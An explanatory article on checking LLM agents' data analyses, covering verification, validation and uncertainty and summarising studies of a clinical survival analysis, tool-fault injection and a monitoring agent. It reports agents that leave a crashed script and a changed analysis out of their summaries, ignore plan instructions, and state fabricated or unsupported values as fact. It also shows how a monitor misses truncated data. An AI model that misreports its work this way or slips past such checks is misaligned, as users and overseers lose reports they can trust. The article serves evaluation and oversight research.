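# Checking the results of LLM agents and reporting their uncertainty

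## Verification, validation and uncertainty: the terms and the setting

A large language model is a program, trained on a very large body of writing, that takes in text and produces text. An agent is such a model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a code interpreter, a database or a search engine. People now give agents whole data analyses, from choosing the data to writing up the finding, and often nobody watches the steps in between. Whoever receives the finding has to work out whether it is correct and how much doubt remains after checking.

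In a made-up example, a transport planner has a table of bus journeys on one route, from the weeks before and after a new bus lane opened on 1 March. The planner asks an agent whether the lane made the buses faster, and by how much. The agent's language model cannot open the table itself, so it writes a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and gives its input. Here the input is a few lines of code that load the table and list its columns. Ordinary software around the model runs the code and adds the output to the text that the model reads next. The model then writes code to split the journeys at 1 March, gets an error message because of a misspelt column name, fixes the code, computes the two averages and stops calling tools. It answers that journeys took 31.4 minutes on average before the lane opened and 29.3 minutes afterwards, so the lane cut journey times by 2.1 minutes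 (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.0, p < 0.001).

A run is everything from the request to that last sentence, including all the tool calls and their outputs. Research papers often call it a trajectory. If the planner sends the same request again, that starts a second run, and its code may well be different.

### Verification and validation

Software engineers distinguished between two kinds of correctness, verification and validation, long before there were agents. In 1984, Barry Boehm expressed the distinction as two questions, which the textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats. The question for verification is "am I building the product right?" and the question for validation is "am I building the right product?" A program that meets its specification in every detail can still be useless to the people who ordered it if the specification was wrong.

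Builders of computer simulations defined both terms more precisely, since their programs have to match something outside the computer. Sargent (2015), in *An Introductory Tutorial on Verification and Validation of Simulation Models*, defines verification as ensuring that the program and its implementation are correct. Validation means showing that the model, within its domain, has "a satisfactory range of accuracy consistent with the intended application of the model". On this definition, a model is valid only for a particular question, under particular conditions and to a required accuracy, so a model that serves several questions has to be validated for each. Sargent wants developers to set the required accuracy before they start building the model or very soon after.

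*Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012), a study by the National Research Council, a US scientific advisory body, defines the terms in much the same way and illustrates them with a ball dropped from a tower. The model includes only gravity, and its equation has an exact solution, so anyone can check the program against it. For a bowling ball, the predicted time agrees well with a measured drop from 60 metres. A basketball is far more sensitive to air resistance, which the model leaves out. The program would still solve its equation correctly, so it passes verification but fails validation for the basketball.

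In the reverse case, the plan passes validation but the work fails verification. Suppose the planner in the bus lane example asks for a sounder design, which compares the change on this route with the change over the same weeks on a similar route without a bus lane. Weather and school holidays affect both routes, so their effects should largely cancel out, and the design may well be adequate for the planner's purpose. But the table gives the day before the month, and the agent's code reads the month first, so it puts a journey on 3 February (03/02) in the "after" group as 2 March.

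Simulation specialists would describe the second case differently, because for them validation means comparing a program's output with measurements, which presupposes a working program. Oberkampf and Trucano (2002), in *Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics*, therefore treat verification as the first step of validation. They also warn that several errors can cancel one another and make a faulty solution look validated. An analyst who compares an agent's estimate with a published figure runs the same risk, so agreement is much better evidence if somebody has also examined how the agent reached the estimate.

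Standards bodies define verification and validation inconsistently. The engineers' association IEEE defined validation as testing a program for compliance with specific requirements, without stating which. If the requirements are a written specification, this is roughly what a simulation specialist would call verification. Oberkampf and Trucano expected the confusion to last because people from both traditions work on the same projects. In the international vocabulary of measurement, validation is a kind of verification. JCGM's *VIM3 2.44 verification* requires objective evidence that an item fulfils specified requirements, and JCGM's *VIM3 2.45 validation* adds that the requirements must be adequate for an intended use. A laboratory that has validated a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water would therefore need to validate it again for human serum. ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2019),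 a standard for organisations that check other people's claims, defines validation as confirming that a claim is plausible for its intended future use, and verification as confirming that it is truthfully stated. According to the NPARC Alliance's *Glossary of Verification and Validation Terms*, most dictionaries and many technical people treat the words as synonyms.

From here on, verification means checking that the agent did the work as specified and without error. Validation means checking that the specified work is adequate to the real question and its intended use. These definitions stay close to Boehm's. They also suit data analysis, where there is often no measurement of the truth to compare the output with, so a checker has to judge the plan on its merits.

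### Four questions about one result

A wrong answer rarely shows which step went wrong. Sargent reminds testers that an error may come from the data, the conceptual model, the program or its implementation. For an agent's result, four questions cover the ground:

1. Did the agent use the right data? The records have to be the ones that the question concerns, and all of them. If the planner's export stopped at 10,000 rows, the last weeks of March may be missing.
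2. Is the computation right? Each reported number has to come from code that ran and that did what the answer describes. The 2.1 minutes would fail if the code compared medians while the answer speaks of averages.
3. Is the method right? A plain before-and-after comparison credits the bus lane with anything else that changed around 1 March.
4. Is the wording right? "The lane cut journey times" is a claim about cause. The comparison in the planner's run supports only the weaker statement that journeys were shorter after the lane opened.

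Checking the computation is almost entirely verification and checking the method is almost entirely validation, but checking the data and the wording requires both. For example, an agent can load the wrong file, which is a verification failure, or load the intended file when that file contains no rush-hour journeys, which is a validation failure. Either failure is enough to spoil the result, and the planner may see the same confident sentence in both cases. A silent error is an error that raises no warning and leaves a plausible result.

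### An average over many tasks and the result in hand

Developers usually describe an agent by its success rate on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers. The planner has only one result, and an average success rate is a poor guide to whether that result is correct.

Two agents can both score 80% on a hundred tasks but differ in consistency. Agent A solves the same 80 tasks in every run, while Agent B has an 80% chance of solving each task in each run. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) separates such cases with a measure of outcome consistency. Each task is run several times, and the measure is the average of (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Agent A therefore scores 1, and Agent B, over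 many runs, scores about 0.36.

The difference matters when a user tries to catch errors by running the agent again. On a task with one right answer, if two runs of Agent B disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Agent A will fail again, perhaps with the same wrong answer, and the user may take the repetition for confirmation. The National Research Council applies the same arithmetic to a stockpile of weapons in which each weapon has a 0.1 chance of failure. If that is because the factory turns out one dud in ten, the weapons fail independently. If it is because there is a 10% chance that the science behind the design is mistaken, they all work or all fail together.

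Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, with five runs per task. One benchmark consisted of general assistant tasks that involve web browsing and files, and the other of airline customer service tasks. Where the provider allowed it, they set the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words, to zero, but outcomes still varied. Even at that setting, rounding in the arithmetic and the load on the servers can change what a model produces. With all the models, agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it consistently. Overall reliability improved only a little over 24 months of model releases, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Neither benchmark tests statistical analysis, so the planner cannot use these figures, but a single run can differ from the average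 in other kinds of work too.

Benchmark averages also depend on the answer key. Cuadron and colleagues had already found errors in 24 of the airline set's original 50 tasks, such as wrong reference answers and ambiguous instructions. When Rabanser and colleagues kept only the other 26 tasks, measured accuracy rose markedly for the same agents.

### Three uncertainties

Even after careful checks the planner's 2.1 minutes remains uncertain, for three separate reasons.

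Statistical uncertainty comes from limited or noisy data, given one specification, meaning one complete set of analytical choices such as sample, variables, model and test. Another sample of journeys from the same weeks would have given a slightly different number from 2.1. A confidence interval expresses how different. Say the table holds 400 journeys before the opening and 400 after, and that journey times in each group have a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of one journey from the average) of 6.5 minutes. The standard error, which is the typical amount by which the difference between the two averages would vary from sample to sample, is then

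√(6.5²/400 + 6.5²/400) ≈ 0.46 minutes.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, which gives 2.1 ± 0.9, or 1.2 to 3.0. The 95% means that if someone drew many samples and computed an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true difference. Strictly speaking, it is not the probability that the true difference lies inside this particular interval, although people often read it that way.

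The p-value measures how unusual the data would be if there were no true difference. The planner's estimate lies about 4.6 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were zero, an estimate at least that far from zero in either direction would occur in roughly five samples in a million, hence "p < 0.001". Researchers in many fields call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. A small p-value is not the probability that the bus lane had no effect, and it does not show that the effect is large. With enough journeys, even a saving of two seconds would produce a tiny p-value.

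Both calculations assume that the journeys are independent and the measurements are sound. In the falling-ball example, the interval accounts for random timing errors. But a stopwatch that runs fast shifts every reading in the same direction, and the National Research Council notes that an undetected error of this kind makes the uncertainty harder to estimate correctly.

Analytic-choice uncertainty is the spread of results across defensible specifications. One analyst leaves out the day a water main burst and gets 2.1 minutes, another keeps it and gets 1.4, and neither has made a mistake. Collecting more journeys of the same kind may not bring their results closer.

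Run reliability is the probability that a run's final result is correct. If the agent mixes up the dates in one run out of ten, a randomly chosen result has at least a 10% chance of being wrong, however narrow its interval. An agent can also state how likely its result is to be correct. Calibration is the agreement between this stated confidence and the observed share of correct answers.

The confidence interval covers only statistical uncertainty. The National Research Council points out that even its textbook interval for the falling ball leaves out numerical error and the mismatch between model and reality. An interval of 1.2 to 3.0 minutes would look just as precise if it were computed from the wrong weeks.

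### Why agents are harder to check than ordinary software

Verification needs a specification to check against. The author of a payroll program can get one from the tax rules and the contracts. But the planner's request leaves open which journeys count, which weeks to compare, whether to use averages or medians, and how large a saving would matter. The agent settles these points as it works, sometimes in code that nobody reads. Whoever checks the work has to reconstruct the specification before verifying anything, and then judge whether it was sensible.

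An ordinary program also stays the same after a team tests it, whereas an agent may write new code in every run, so last week's test may not cover today's code. Small changes in the request can affect how well an agent does. When Rabanser and colleagues rephrased each task in five ways that kept the meaning, many models did worse, although most coped well with tool failures that the researchers caused on purpose. A colleague's good experience with a slightly different prompt is therefore weak evidence about the planner's run.

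Finally, the true answer is usually unknown. Testers of scientific software rely on problems with known solutions, and even passing many tests cannot prove that a code is free of errors. In the planner's case, nobody can measure how long the buses would have taken in March without the lane. A partial test is often possible. In the falling-ball example, the experimenters wanted to predict a drop of 100 metres but had a tower only 60 metres high, so they used drops of up to 50 metres to predict the one from 60. The prediction held, though the National Research Council concedes that confidence in the figure for 100 metres remains hard to quantify. The planner could have the agent's code compare two ordinary fortnights in January, when no bus lane opened and the difference should be near zero.

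Oberkampf and Trucano observe that verification and validation have no clear point of completion, and that when they stop usually depends on the budget and the intended use. According to Sargent, each further gain in confidence tends to cost more than the last and be worth less to the user. A planner can stop testing early when writing a newsletter item, but should test for much longer before asking the council for ten more bus lanes.

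## Silent errors: a clinical analysis checked line by line

Silent errors are the most likely to survive a short round of testing, because other failures are easier to notice. If an agent's code crashes, the tool returns an error message. If an agent cites a paper that does not exist, a reader can discover this with a library search, without looking at the data. An agent that reports it could not finish has wasted the user's time but has left no wrong number to act on. But in the bus lane example, code that mixes up days and months still produces two averages, a difference and a confidence interval, just as correct code would.

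Whether an error is silent also depends on where someone looks. A reader of the final summary can't tell that a table has twice as many rows as it should, but anyone who prints the row count can see it immediately.

Rawat and Flek (2026), in *Plausible but Wrong*, separated silent errors from crashes when they tested CMBAgent, an open-source agent system for astrophysics. Fourteen of their tasks required calculations with CAMB, a cosmology program. They first checked only the shape of the output file, which needed at least two columns of numbers and 95% of the expected points. Then they scored whether the agent had given CAMB the right settings and whether the curve matched a reference solution. The main failure was valid code that ran and returned plausible but wrong numbers. A harder task asked for the expansion rate of the universe from supernova data that cannot determine it without an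 independent measure of distance. A reliable agent should point this out. The system often returned physically inconsistent estimates without a warning on stress tests of this kind. The baseline model was GPT-4o-mini, which was old by 2026, so current agents may fail less often.

### A published analysis and its 27 repetitions

Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), from University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital, traced silent errors through a complete medical analysis in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*. They compared the agent's work with a trusted earlier analysis of the same data (the reference analysis), which some of them had published with public data and code. *Insights from survival analyses during 12 years of anti-VEGF therapy* (Fu and colleagues, 2020) studied 7,802 eyes with neovascular age-related macular degeneration, a disease in which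 abnormal blood vessels damage the centre of the retina. Patients receive repeated injections into the eye, and clinics measure their vision by the number of letters they can read on a chart. The analysis measured how long an eye took to reach 70 letters, how long it stayed at that level, and how long it took to decline to 35 letters or fewer.

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics for such waiting times. Many eyes have not reached 70 letters by their last visit, so the analyst knows only that their wait is longer than the time observed. Leaving those eyes out would make recovery look faster than it is. The Kaplan–Meier method instead counts each eye for as long as the clinic followed it, and estimates the share of eyes that have reached the outcome by each point in time.

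The hazard is the rate at which the event happens at a given moment among those that are still waiting for it, and a hazard ratio compares two such rates. Analysts usually estimate it with a Cox model, which takes the hazard at time t to be

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βx),

where x is a feature such as vision at the first injection and h₀(t) is the hazard when x is zero. One extra unit of x multiplies the hazard by exp(β), and that is the hazard ratio. Therneau, Atkinson and Crowson (2026), in *Using Time-Dependent Covariates in the Cox Model*, compare the model to a lottery with a drawing each time an event occurs. Everyone still waiting holds tickets, and the model looks for the allocation of tickets that best predicts the winners. Fu and colleagues found a hazard ratio of 1.43 per five letters of starting vision for reaching 70 letters. At any moment, then, an eye that started five letters better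 reached the goal at a rate 43% higher, other things being equal.

Wu and colleagues gave this dataset to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three modes, with three levels of instruction in each. In Chat, the agent answers in conversation and cannot run scripts by itself. In Code, it writes and runs R or Python programs on the user's computer. Cowork gives it the most freedom, including the choice of programming language. At the lowest level of instruction, the agent received only the data and a description of the variables, and had to propose research questions. At the middle level, it received the definitions of the three outcomes, wrote its own analysis plan and carried it out. At the highest level, it received a plan that the researchers had drafted from the published methods. The researchers ran each combination three times, for a total of 27 runs.

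The nine runs at the lowest level produced 18 questions, which two graders rated 4.2 out of 5 on average for importance and 3.0 for novelty. A clinician can judge a question by reading it. The other 18 runs were supposed to produce numbers, but one Cowork run failed completely and left no output. For the remaining 17, the researchers compared the numbers with the reference analysis, the result text with the log of what the code had printed, and the written conclusions with the published paper. Where the numbers differed from the reference, one researcher read the script line by line.

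The table gives some of the results for the first outcome, time to 70 letters. A dash means that the researchers list no value.

| Run | Eyes included | Hazard ratio per five letters | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference analysis | 5,978 | 1.434 | 0.749 |
| Own plan, Code, all three runs | 5,794 | about 1.44 (reported as 1.075 per letter) | 0.749 |
| Own plan, Cowork, run 2 | 5,978 | 1.329 | 0.668 |
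| Own plan, Cowork, run 3 | 5,794 | 1.427 | – |
| Supplied plan, Chat, run 2 | 5,978 | 1.219 | – |
| Supplied plan, Code, run 2 | 5,978 | 1.436 | 0.753 |
| Supplied plan, Cowork, run 2 | 5,809 | 1.261 | 0.867 |

### Errors in the code

In seven of the nine runs with its own plan, the agent analysed 5,794 eyes instead of 5,978. Wu and colleagues traced the loss in the Chat and Code runs to a strict inequality, which keeps only values above a limit (x > 0, say), whereas a non-strict one (x ≥ 0) also keeps values equal to it. The 184 missing eyes had values exactly at the limit, so a one-character difference in the code excluded them.

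The missing eyes are 3% of the total, and losing them hardly changed the hazard ratio. Anyone who compared only the hazard ratio with the published one would have approved the analysis. The small change was partly luck, since cases on a boundary can easily differ from the others. The error almost disappeared in runs with the supplied plan, which spelled out who was eligible. Wu and colleagues write that every completed run at this level had the right number of eyes, but their table lists one with 5,809.

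The supplied plan told the agent to leave the number of injections out of the Cox formula and explained why. According to Wu and colleagues, the agent included it anyway in every run that split each eye's follow-up into intervals as the plan described.

Analysts split follow-up in this way when a value changes over time. Each interval becomes one row of data, with the value known at its start. The count of injections grows as treatment goes on, but in most runs the agent did not code it as changing. A Cox model must never use information from the future, and a fixed total includes injections the patient has not yet received. Therneau and colleagues describe a notorious case from breast cancer research, in which analysts grouped patients by the share of planned chemotherapy they eventually received. Patients who died early could not finish the course, so a low dose appeared to cause death.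 The result could encourage doctors to delay dose reductions that patients needed, and Therneau and colleagues write that it harmed patients.

In four of the runs with a supplied plan, the hazard ratio for starting vision fell to between 1.22 and 1.26. In the other four that finished, it stayed at about 1.43. Therneau and colleagues warn that using future data often produces a large bias and sometimes hardly any, and that it is nearly impossible to predict which. All these runs used the same data, so the details of the code must have made the difference, but Wu and colleagues do not explain how. A user who received one of the runs that stayed near 1.43 would have a figure that matched the published one, even though the formula behind it broke the plan.

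Wu and colleagues suspect that language models copy a visible pattern more reliably than they deliberately leave something out. They recommend that plans give the reason for each exclusion, but the supplied plan already did. Their other recommendation, to check the model formula line by line, therefore looks much safer.

In the Cowork run with 5,809 eyes, the agent wrote its program in Python, although the reference script is in R. It split the follow-up into too many intervals, producing 83,088 rows (about 14 per eye) instead of the reference's 35,949 (about 6 per eye). The concordance rose from 0.749 to 0.867.

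*Concordance* (Therneau and Atkinson, 2022) defines this statistic as the share of pairs that a model ranks in the right order. For a Cox model, a pair is in the right order if the eye with the higher risk score has the event sooner. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. A rise to 0.867 therefore makes the model look much better, and a user is more likely to welcome it than to investigate it.

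Finer intervals should not have this effect by themselves. Therneau and colleagues explain that a correct calculation uses only one row per person at any moment, however many rows there are. They add that overlapping intervals for the same person are almost always a data error. Wu and colleagues blame the over-splitting and differences between software libraries, but don't say which step inflated the figure. They note that nobody could have detected the problem from the model's output alone, and recommend checking the row count in the log.

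**An unusual unit.** Five of the runs with the agent's own plan gave the hazard ratio per letter, as 1.075, although eye specialists usually give it per five letters. Hazard ratios multiply, so the conversion is

1.075⁵ = 1.075 × 1.075 × 1.075 × 1.075 × 1.075 ≈ 1.44.

The arithmetic in these runs was right, and the agent's figure of 1.075 per letter agrees with the reference value of 1.434 per five letters. But a clinician who misses the words "per letter" and compares 1.075 with the published 1.43 may conclude that the agent found a much weaker effect. Multiplying the 7.5% increase by five is also wrong, because the increase compounds to 44% over five letters, not 37.5%.

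### From wrong numbers to clinical advice

In nearly all runs the result text matched the log, and in most runs the researchers found no invented values. Because the agent copied the numbers accurately, any errors the code had made also appeared in the text.

One exception was a Chat run in which the agent planned to treat vision as a continuous score, per five letters, but wrote a script that divided vision into categories and crashed. The agent then corrected the analysis and reported the new results without mentioning the crash or the change. It was right to fix the code, but the omission hid a failure that had been visible, and anyone checking the summary against the original script would have been reading the wrong program.

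The Cowork run with too many intervals also reversed an effect. For the second outcome, the event is losing the 70-letter level, so a hazard ratio above 1 means that good vision ends sooner. The run had the direction backwards, and the agent wrote that better starting vision was "paradoxically associated with shorter duration" of good vision. The word "paradoxically" marks the result as contrary to medical expectation. A careful analyst would have rechecked the code for that reason, but the agent confidently interpreted the result, and a reader without the code might well have taken it for a discovery.

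In another Cowork run, the hazard ratio for starting vision was fine, at 1.427, but the agent reported that the drug aflibercept was better at getting eyes to 70 letters. The published analysis found no drug effect on that outcome. Of the errors in the study, this is perhaps the easiest to imagine influencing a prescription.

A clinician rated the 17 written summaries on interpretation, clinical implications and agreement with the published findings. Only eight were satisfactory on all three. Seven had minor issues, and the two with the reversed effect and the drug claim had clinically meaningful errors. The reviewer was judging the prose, so a satisfactory rating did not mean the analysis was sound, and three of the eight satisfactory summaries were based on the cohort with 184 eyes missing. Wu and colleagues also list two Code runs as having identical analyses, yet one summary was fully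 satisfactory and the other reported an association that is not in the published paper.

### What a finished run, a good plan and a repeat can prove

Seventeen of the 18 analyses finished, so knowing that an analysis had finished barely helped to tell good results from bad ones. Agents usually repair their code until it runs, which removes the errors that cause crashes and leaves the others.

A sound plan was not much better evidence of a correct result. All nine plans that the agent wrote named the right statistical methods, but the two best plans led to the worst outputs. One was the plan for the run that crashed. The other excluded the injection count, but the agent's code included it and produced a hazard ratio of 1.329. The least specific plan led to the right number of eyes and a hazard ratio of 1.427. Nine plans are far too few to show that planning and coding quality are unrelated,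 and these results are not a reason to write vaguer plans. But the plan and the code need to be checked separately. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to language models producing text and code by functionally distinct processes, but they did not test this explanation, and they allow that the model may have lost track of a long input.

Repeating a run does not reveal an error that the agent makes every time. All three Code runs with the agent's own plan lost the same 184 eyes, used the same unusual unit and gave the same hazard ratio to three decimal places. Independent checks are less useful when the checkers share errors, and here every run used the same model.

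All 17 completed runs gave a Kaplan–Meier median of 0.54 years for how long eyes kept 70 letters, but *Insights from survival analyses during 12 years of anti-VEGF therapy* gives 1.1 years, about twice as long. The medians for the other two outcomes match the published ones. Wu and colleagues take the agreement between runs as a sign that the agent may be dependable at this step, and they do not discuss the gap. The agent may have made the same mistake 17 times, or the definition in the instructions may differ from the one behind the published figure, for instance in whether a single bad visit ends the period of good vision. The agreement between runs cannot show which explanation is right, but running the public script probably would.

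When Wu and colleagues questioned the model in separate sessions without any files, it could give the published cohort size of 5,978 and hazard ratio of 1.43. In the analysis runs, however, the agent followed its own logs and reported a cohort size of 5,794 or a hazard ratio of 1.329. Wu and colleagues cite this as evidence that the agent ran the analysis rather than reciting the paper. That is reassuring, but it also means that an agent can fail to use a figure that would reveal its error, even when the model can recall that figure.

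The reference analysis has weaknesses of its own. A Cox model normally assumes that each hazard ratio stays constant over time. If starting vision matters a lot in the first year and hardly at all in the tenth, a single ratio describes neither year well. Wu and colleagues tested the reference model and found that several important variables violated this assumption. They also found that the original code did not account for the correlation between data from the same patient. An agent that reproduced the reference exactly would have reproduced these flaws.

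In the original runs, the agent never tested the assumption, though it mentioned it in the text of one run. When the researchers later asked for diagnostic tests, the agent ran them in 17 of 18 runs. The article describes these in one place as tests for overlap between variables and in another as tests of the constant-ratio assumption. In two runs, the agent also corrected the violations without being asked. The agent could do the checks, and a sentence in the instructions was enough to get them, which is probably the study's easiest lesson to apply.

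### How far the findings reach, and how to test another agent

This pilot study tested one agent on one dataset that people had already cleaned by hand. Raw hospital records would add other kinds of errors, including incomplete data. With three runs per combination, differences between the modes could easily be chance, and the modes also differ in their tools and software. The model's knowledge of the published results may have helped it choose suitable methods. Wu and colleagues acknowledge most of this. Their procedure reserved a full reading of the code for runs whose numbers deviated from the reference, so it may also have missed some errors, particularly those that left the numbers unchanged.

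The error rates are therefore weak evidence about other agents or fields. The kinds of error are more likely to recur elsewhere, since boundaries, units, exclusions and row counts matter in almost any analysis. Wu and colleagues sort the errors by whether they arose in the plan, between the plan and the code, between the code and the result text, or between the code and the clinical narrative. Most of their remedies are simple instructions. A plan should state whether each limit is inclusive, name the programming language, require diagnostics, and avoid phrases such as "may be used", which one of the agent's plans applied to the injection count. A checker should also confirm that the summary and the script belong to the same log.

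They also propose a minimum framework, in seven parts, for testing a new agent or model release:

1. Use a real dataset with a trusted reference analysis. An unpublished one is best, because the model cannot have seen the answers.
2. Score each stage separately, so that a good plan cannot hide bad code.
3. Repeat the test with different amounts of guidance.
4. Read the formulas, eligibility rules and row structure as well as the main estimates.
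5. Compare the code directly with the plan.
6. Have a clinician judge the direction of each effect, any causal language and whether the conclusions make biological sense.
7. Keep a checklist of recurring errors, and see which ones disappear in the next release and which new ones turn up.

Most users will have no reference analysis for their own question, since with one they would not need the agent. They can still use the framework to decide which steps to inspect, but somebody has to read the code. Wu and colleagues call the time this takes a "verification time-tax" and think it cancels much of the time that the agent saves, although they give no figure in hours. An experienced data scientist can audit a script quickly, but a novice, who has the most to gain from an agent that writes statistical code, may be unable to audit it at all.

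## Did the agent use the right data, and all of it?

A correct calculation is useless if it runs on the wrong data. Users who can't audit an agent's script can still check its data with little or no code. They can count the rows the agent loaded, look up the first and last dates, or compare a sum with a total from the accounts.

### Four data errors

An agent may use the wrong source, take the wrong subset or definition, receive a stale or corrupted value, or get an incomplete return.

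Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026), in *From FAIR to AWARE*, list 28 incidents from four agent systems that their group built for climate and environmental research. They chose the incidents to illustrate kinds of failure, so the list can't be used to estimate error rates. Several involved the wrong source. When a user asked for an Antarctic ice-core record, the top result was from Greenland, because the search matched ice-core vocabulary and ignored the hemisphere. A request for ocean measurements from 2019 returned good records of the right type, but from 2006.

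In other cases the source was right but the system read the wrong part of it. For about fourteen months, one system looked up negative longitudes on a grid numbered from 0 to 360 degrees. Users who asked about places in the Americas got plausible temperatures from near the Greenwich meridian.

Agents can also choose the wrong data because of how they define a term. *EarthRecord* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) asked agents whether winters at one site had fewer snow days after 2013. The reference answer is that they did. All 13 runs that counted October to April or a longer period as winter found this decrease, and none of the 10 that counted only December to February did. One model, GPT-6.1 Sol, used the short winter in one run and a longer one in the other two.

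In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) tested how five agents handle stale data. They asked for the most recent population of India, but replaced the tool's current figure, about 1.43 billion, with the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion. Three of the agents presented the old figure as current, even though the tool's response included the year.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) describes a case in which a tool returned only half the rows of a table. The agent reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00", but the correct total was $48,750.

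That answer is grounded, meaning that anyone can recompute the value from what the tools returned, and the half-table does add up to $32,000. A provenance record, which links a claim to the data and code behind it, would show a correct sum of real rows. Only the words "across all rows" are false, and nothing in the tool's output contradicts them.

### What agents do when a tool fails

Kaynar and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University found this case by fault injection, which means deliberately breaking part of a system to see how the rest responds. They wrote 30 tasks that each needed two to seven tool calls, and gave agents eight tools, including a file reader, a database and a web service. In each test run, one tool call failed in one of nine ways. Some faults were temporary, so repeating the call had a 50% chance of working. The others were persistent, so the agent had to find another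 route to the data or report that the data was unavailable. Every task had a known answer and an alternative route.

The researchers tested four models as agents: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The Llama models date from 2024, and none of the four was among the strongest available in late 2026. The researchers ran each combination of task and fault three times and collected 2,100 runs with a fault. A stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, compared each final answer with the known one and classified it as correct, an honest failure, or a wrong or unsupported value stated as fact. Kaynar and colleagues call the last outcome fabrication, even when the agent didn't invent the value, as with the $32,000.

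The agents recovered and gave the correct answer in 19% to 68% of runs, depending on the model, and fabricated in 5.5% to 26%. DeepSeek-V4 was correct most often (68%) and fabricated least often (5.5%). Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct almost as often (63%) but fabricated more than three times as often (19%), so a model with a high success rate could still fabricate in many of the runs where it failed.

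The kind of fault made a large difference:

| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data, no error message | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Script ended with an error code | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
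| Not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

The 38.3% for partial data is probably too low because it includes runs where the fault changed nothing. This happened in 84 of the 307 runs where the fault fired, for instance because the table had only one row.

Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the fault matters more than the model. In their data, the fault explains about 6% of the variance in fabrication and the model about 4%, so most of the variance comes from something else, presumably the task and chance. Partial data was still the worst fault for every agent, and DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 27% of the runs with partial data.

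### Silent ingestion

In these runs, agents fabricated less often after many failed attempts than after few, even though they had fewer steps left. On persistent faults, agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7% of runs, compared with 21% for those that retried at most once.

When a call returned partial or malformed data, agents rarely repeated it. In 554 of 609 such runs they repeated it at most once, and 28% of those 554 runs ended in fabrication. Kaynar and colleagues call this "silent ingestion", meaning that the agent accepts faulty data as valid when it first arrives, without retrying or flagging a problem, and bases its answer on it.

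Some other difference between the faults could still have caused this pattern. The researchers therefore ran an experiment on 27 tasks in which the same tool call failed each time and only the returned content varied. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs after a misleading partial result, 19.8% after a valid but empty result, and 16.0% after a message that the data were unavailable. For DeepSeek-V4, the rate fell from 25% with partial data to zero with the message. For Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest model, it fell only from 37% to 33%, so that model often made up an answer even after receiving the message.

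Removing written reasoning raised fabrication from 17.3% to 25.6% overall and from 38% to 52% on partial data. Adding an instruction to report unavailable data and never invent a value lowered fabrication to 13.7% overall but did not lower it on partial data, where the rate was 40%. Such an instruction doesn't help an agent that hasn't noticed that data is missing.

### A monitor and its blind spot

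Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor, a second program that watches the agent. Once an error has appeared in a run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviews each further step and can send the agent advice. Before the agent submits its final answer, the monitor applies up to four checks:

1. Grounding. Code picks out the main values in the answer and looks for them in the tool outputs. If none of them is there, the monitor rejects the answer.
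2. Restating. If the answer contains no value that code can check, the monitor asks the agent to state its result again, and then checks that.
3. Recomputing. For a sum, an average or a count, code repeats the calculation on the rows the agent retrieved and rejects a mismatch. This happens before any rejection for lack of grounding, because a correct total may not appear in any tool output.
4. Drift. A language model judges whether the agent has answered a materially different question from the one in the task.

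The agent can revise its answer once after a rejection, so a mistaken rejection doesn't necessarily ruin a correct result. An earlier version of the check asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones, so the researchers moved most of the checking into code.

The monitor raised the share of runs with correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. On partial data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. Without the drift check, it did not fall.

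The $32,000 answer shows why. The monitor engages only after an error, and a truncated table produces no error message. In 224 of the 324 runs with this fault, the monitor never acted. If it had acted, the answer would still have passed, because the sum matches the rows the agent retrieved and answers the user's question. Each check compares the answer with the tool outputs, so it can't detect rows that are missing from both.

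### Wrong values in the right format

A tool call can also return data that is complete but false. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared faults that produce an error message with faults that change a value but keep its format, for example by changing a number by 20% to 60%. Six models made 1,920 attempts at tasks such as booking travel and managing files. The agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked, so in some of the 58.8% they probably reported a problem without detecting the wrong value.

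Kraishan added a line to the prompts of two Claude Haiku 4.5 variants, asking them to check after every call whether the result was what they expected. The detection rate for wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6%.

The reasoning versions of the models in this study noticed fewer faults than the ordinary versions, by 9.3 percentage points. This seems to conflict with the Carnegie Mellon study, where written reasoning helped, but the two studies made different comparisons. Kaynar and colleagues removed the reasoning from the same agents and graded their answers. Kraishan compared separate model variants and counted any fault the agent didn't mention as missed, even if the agent had noticed it.

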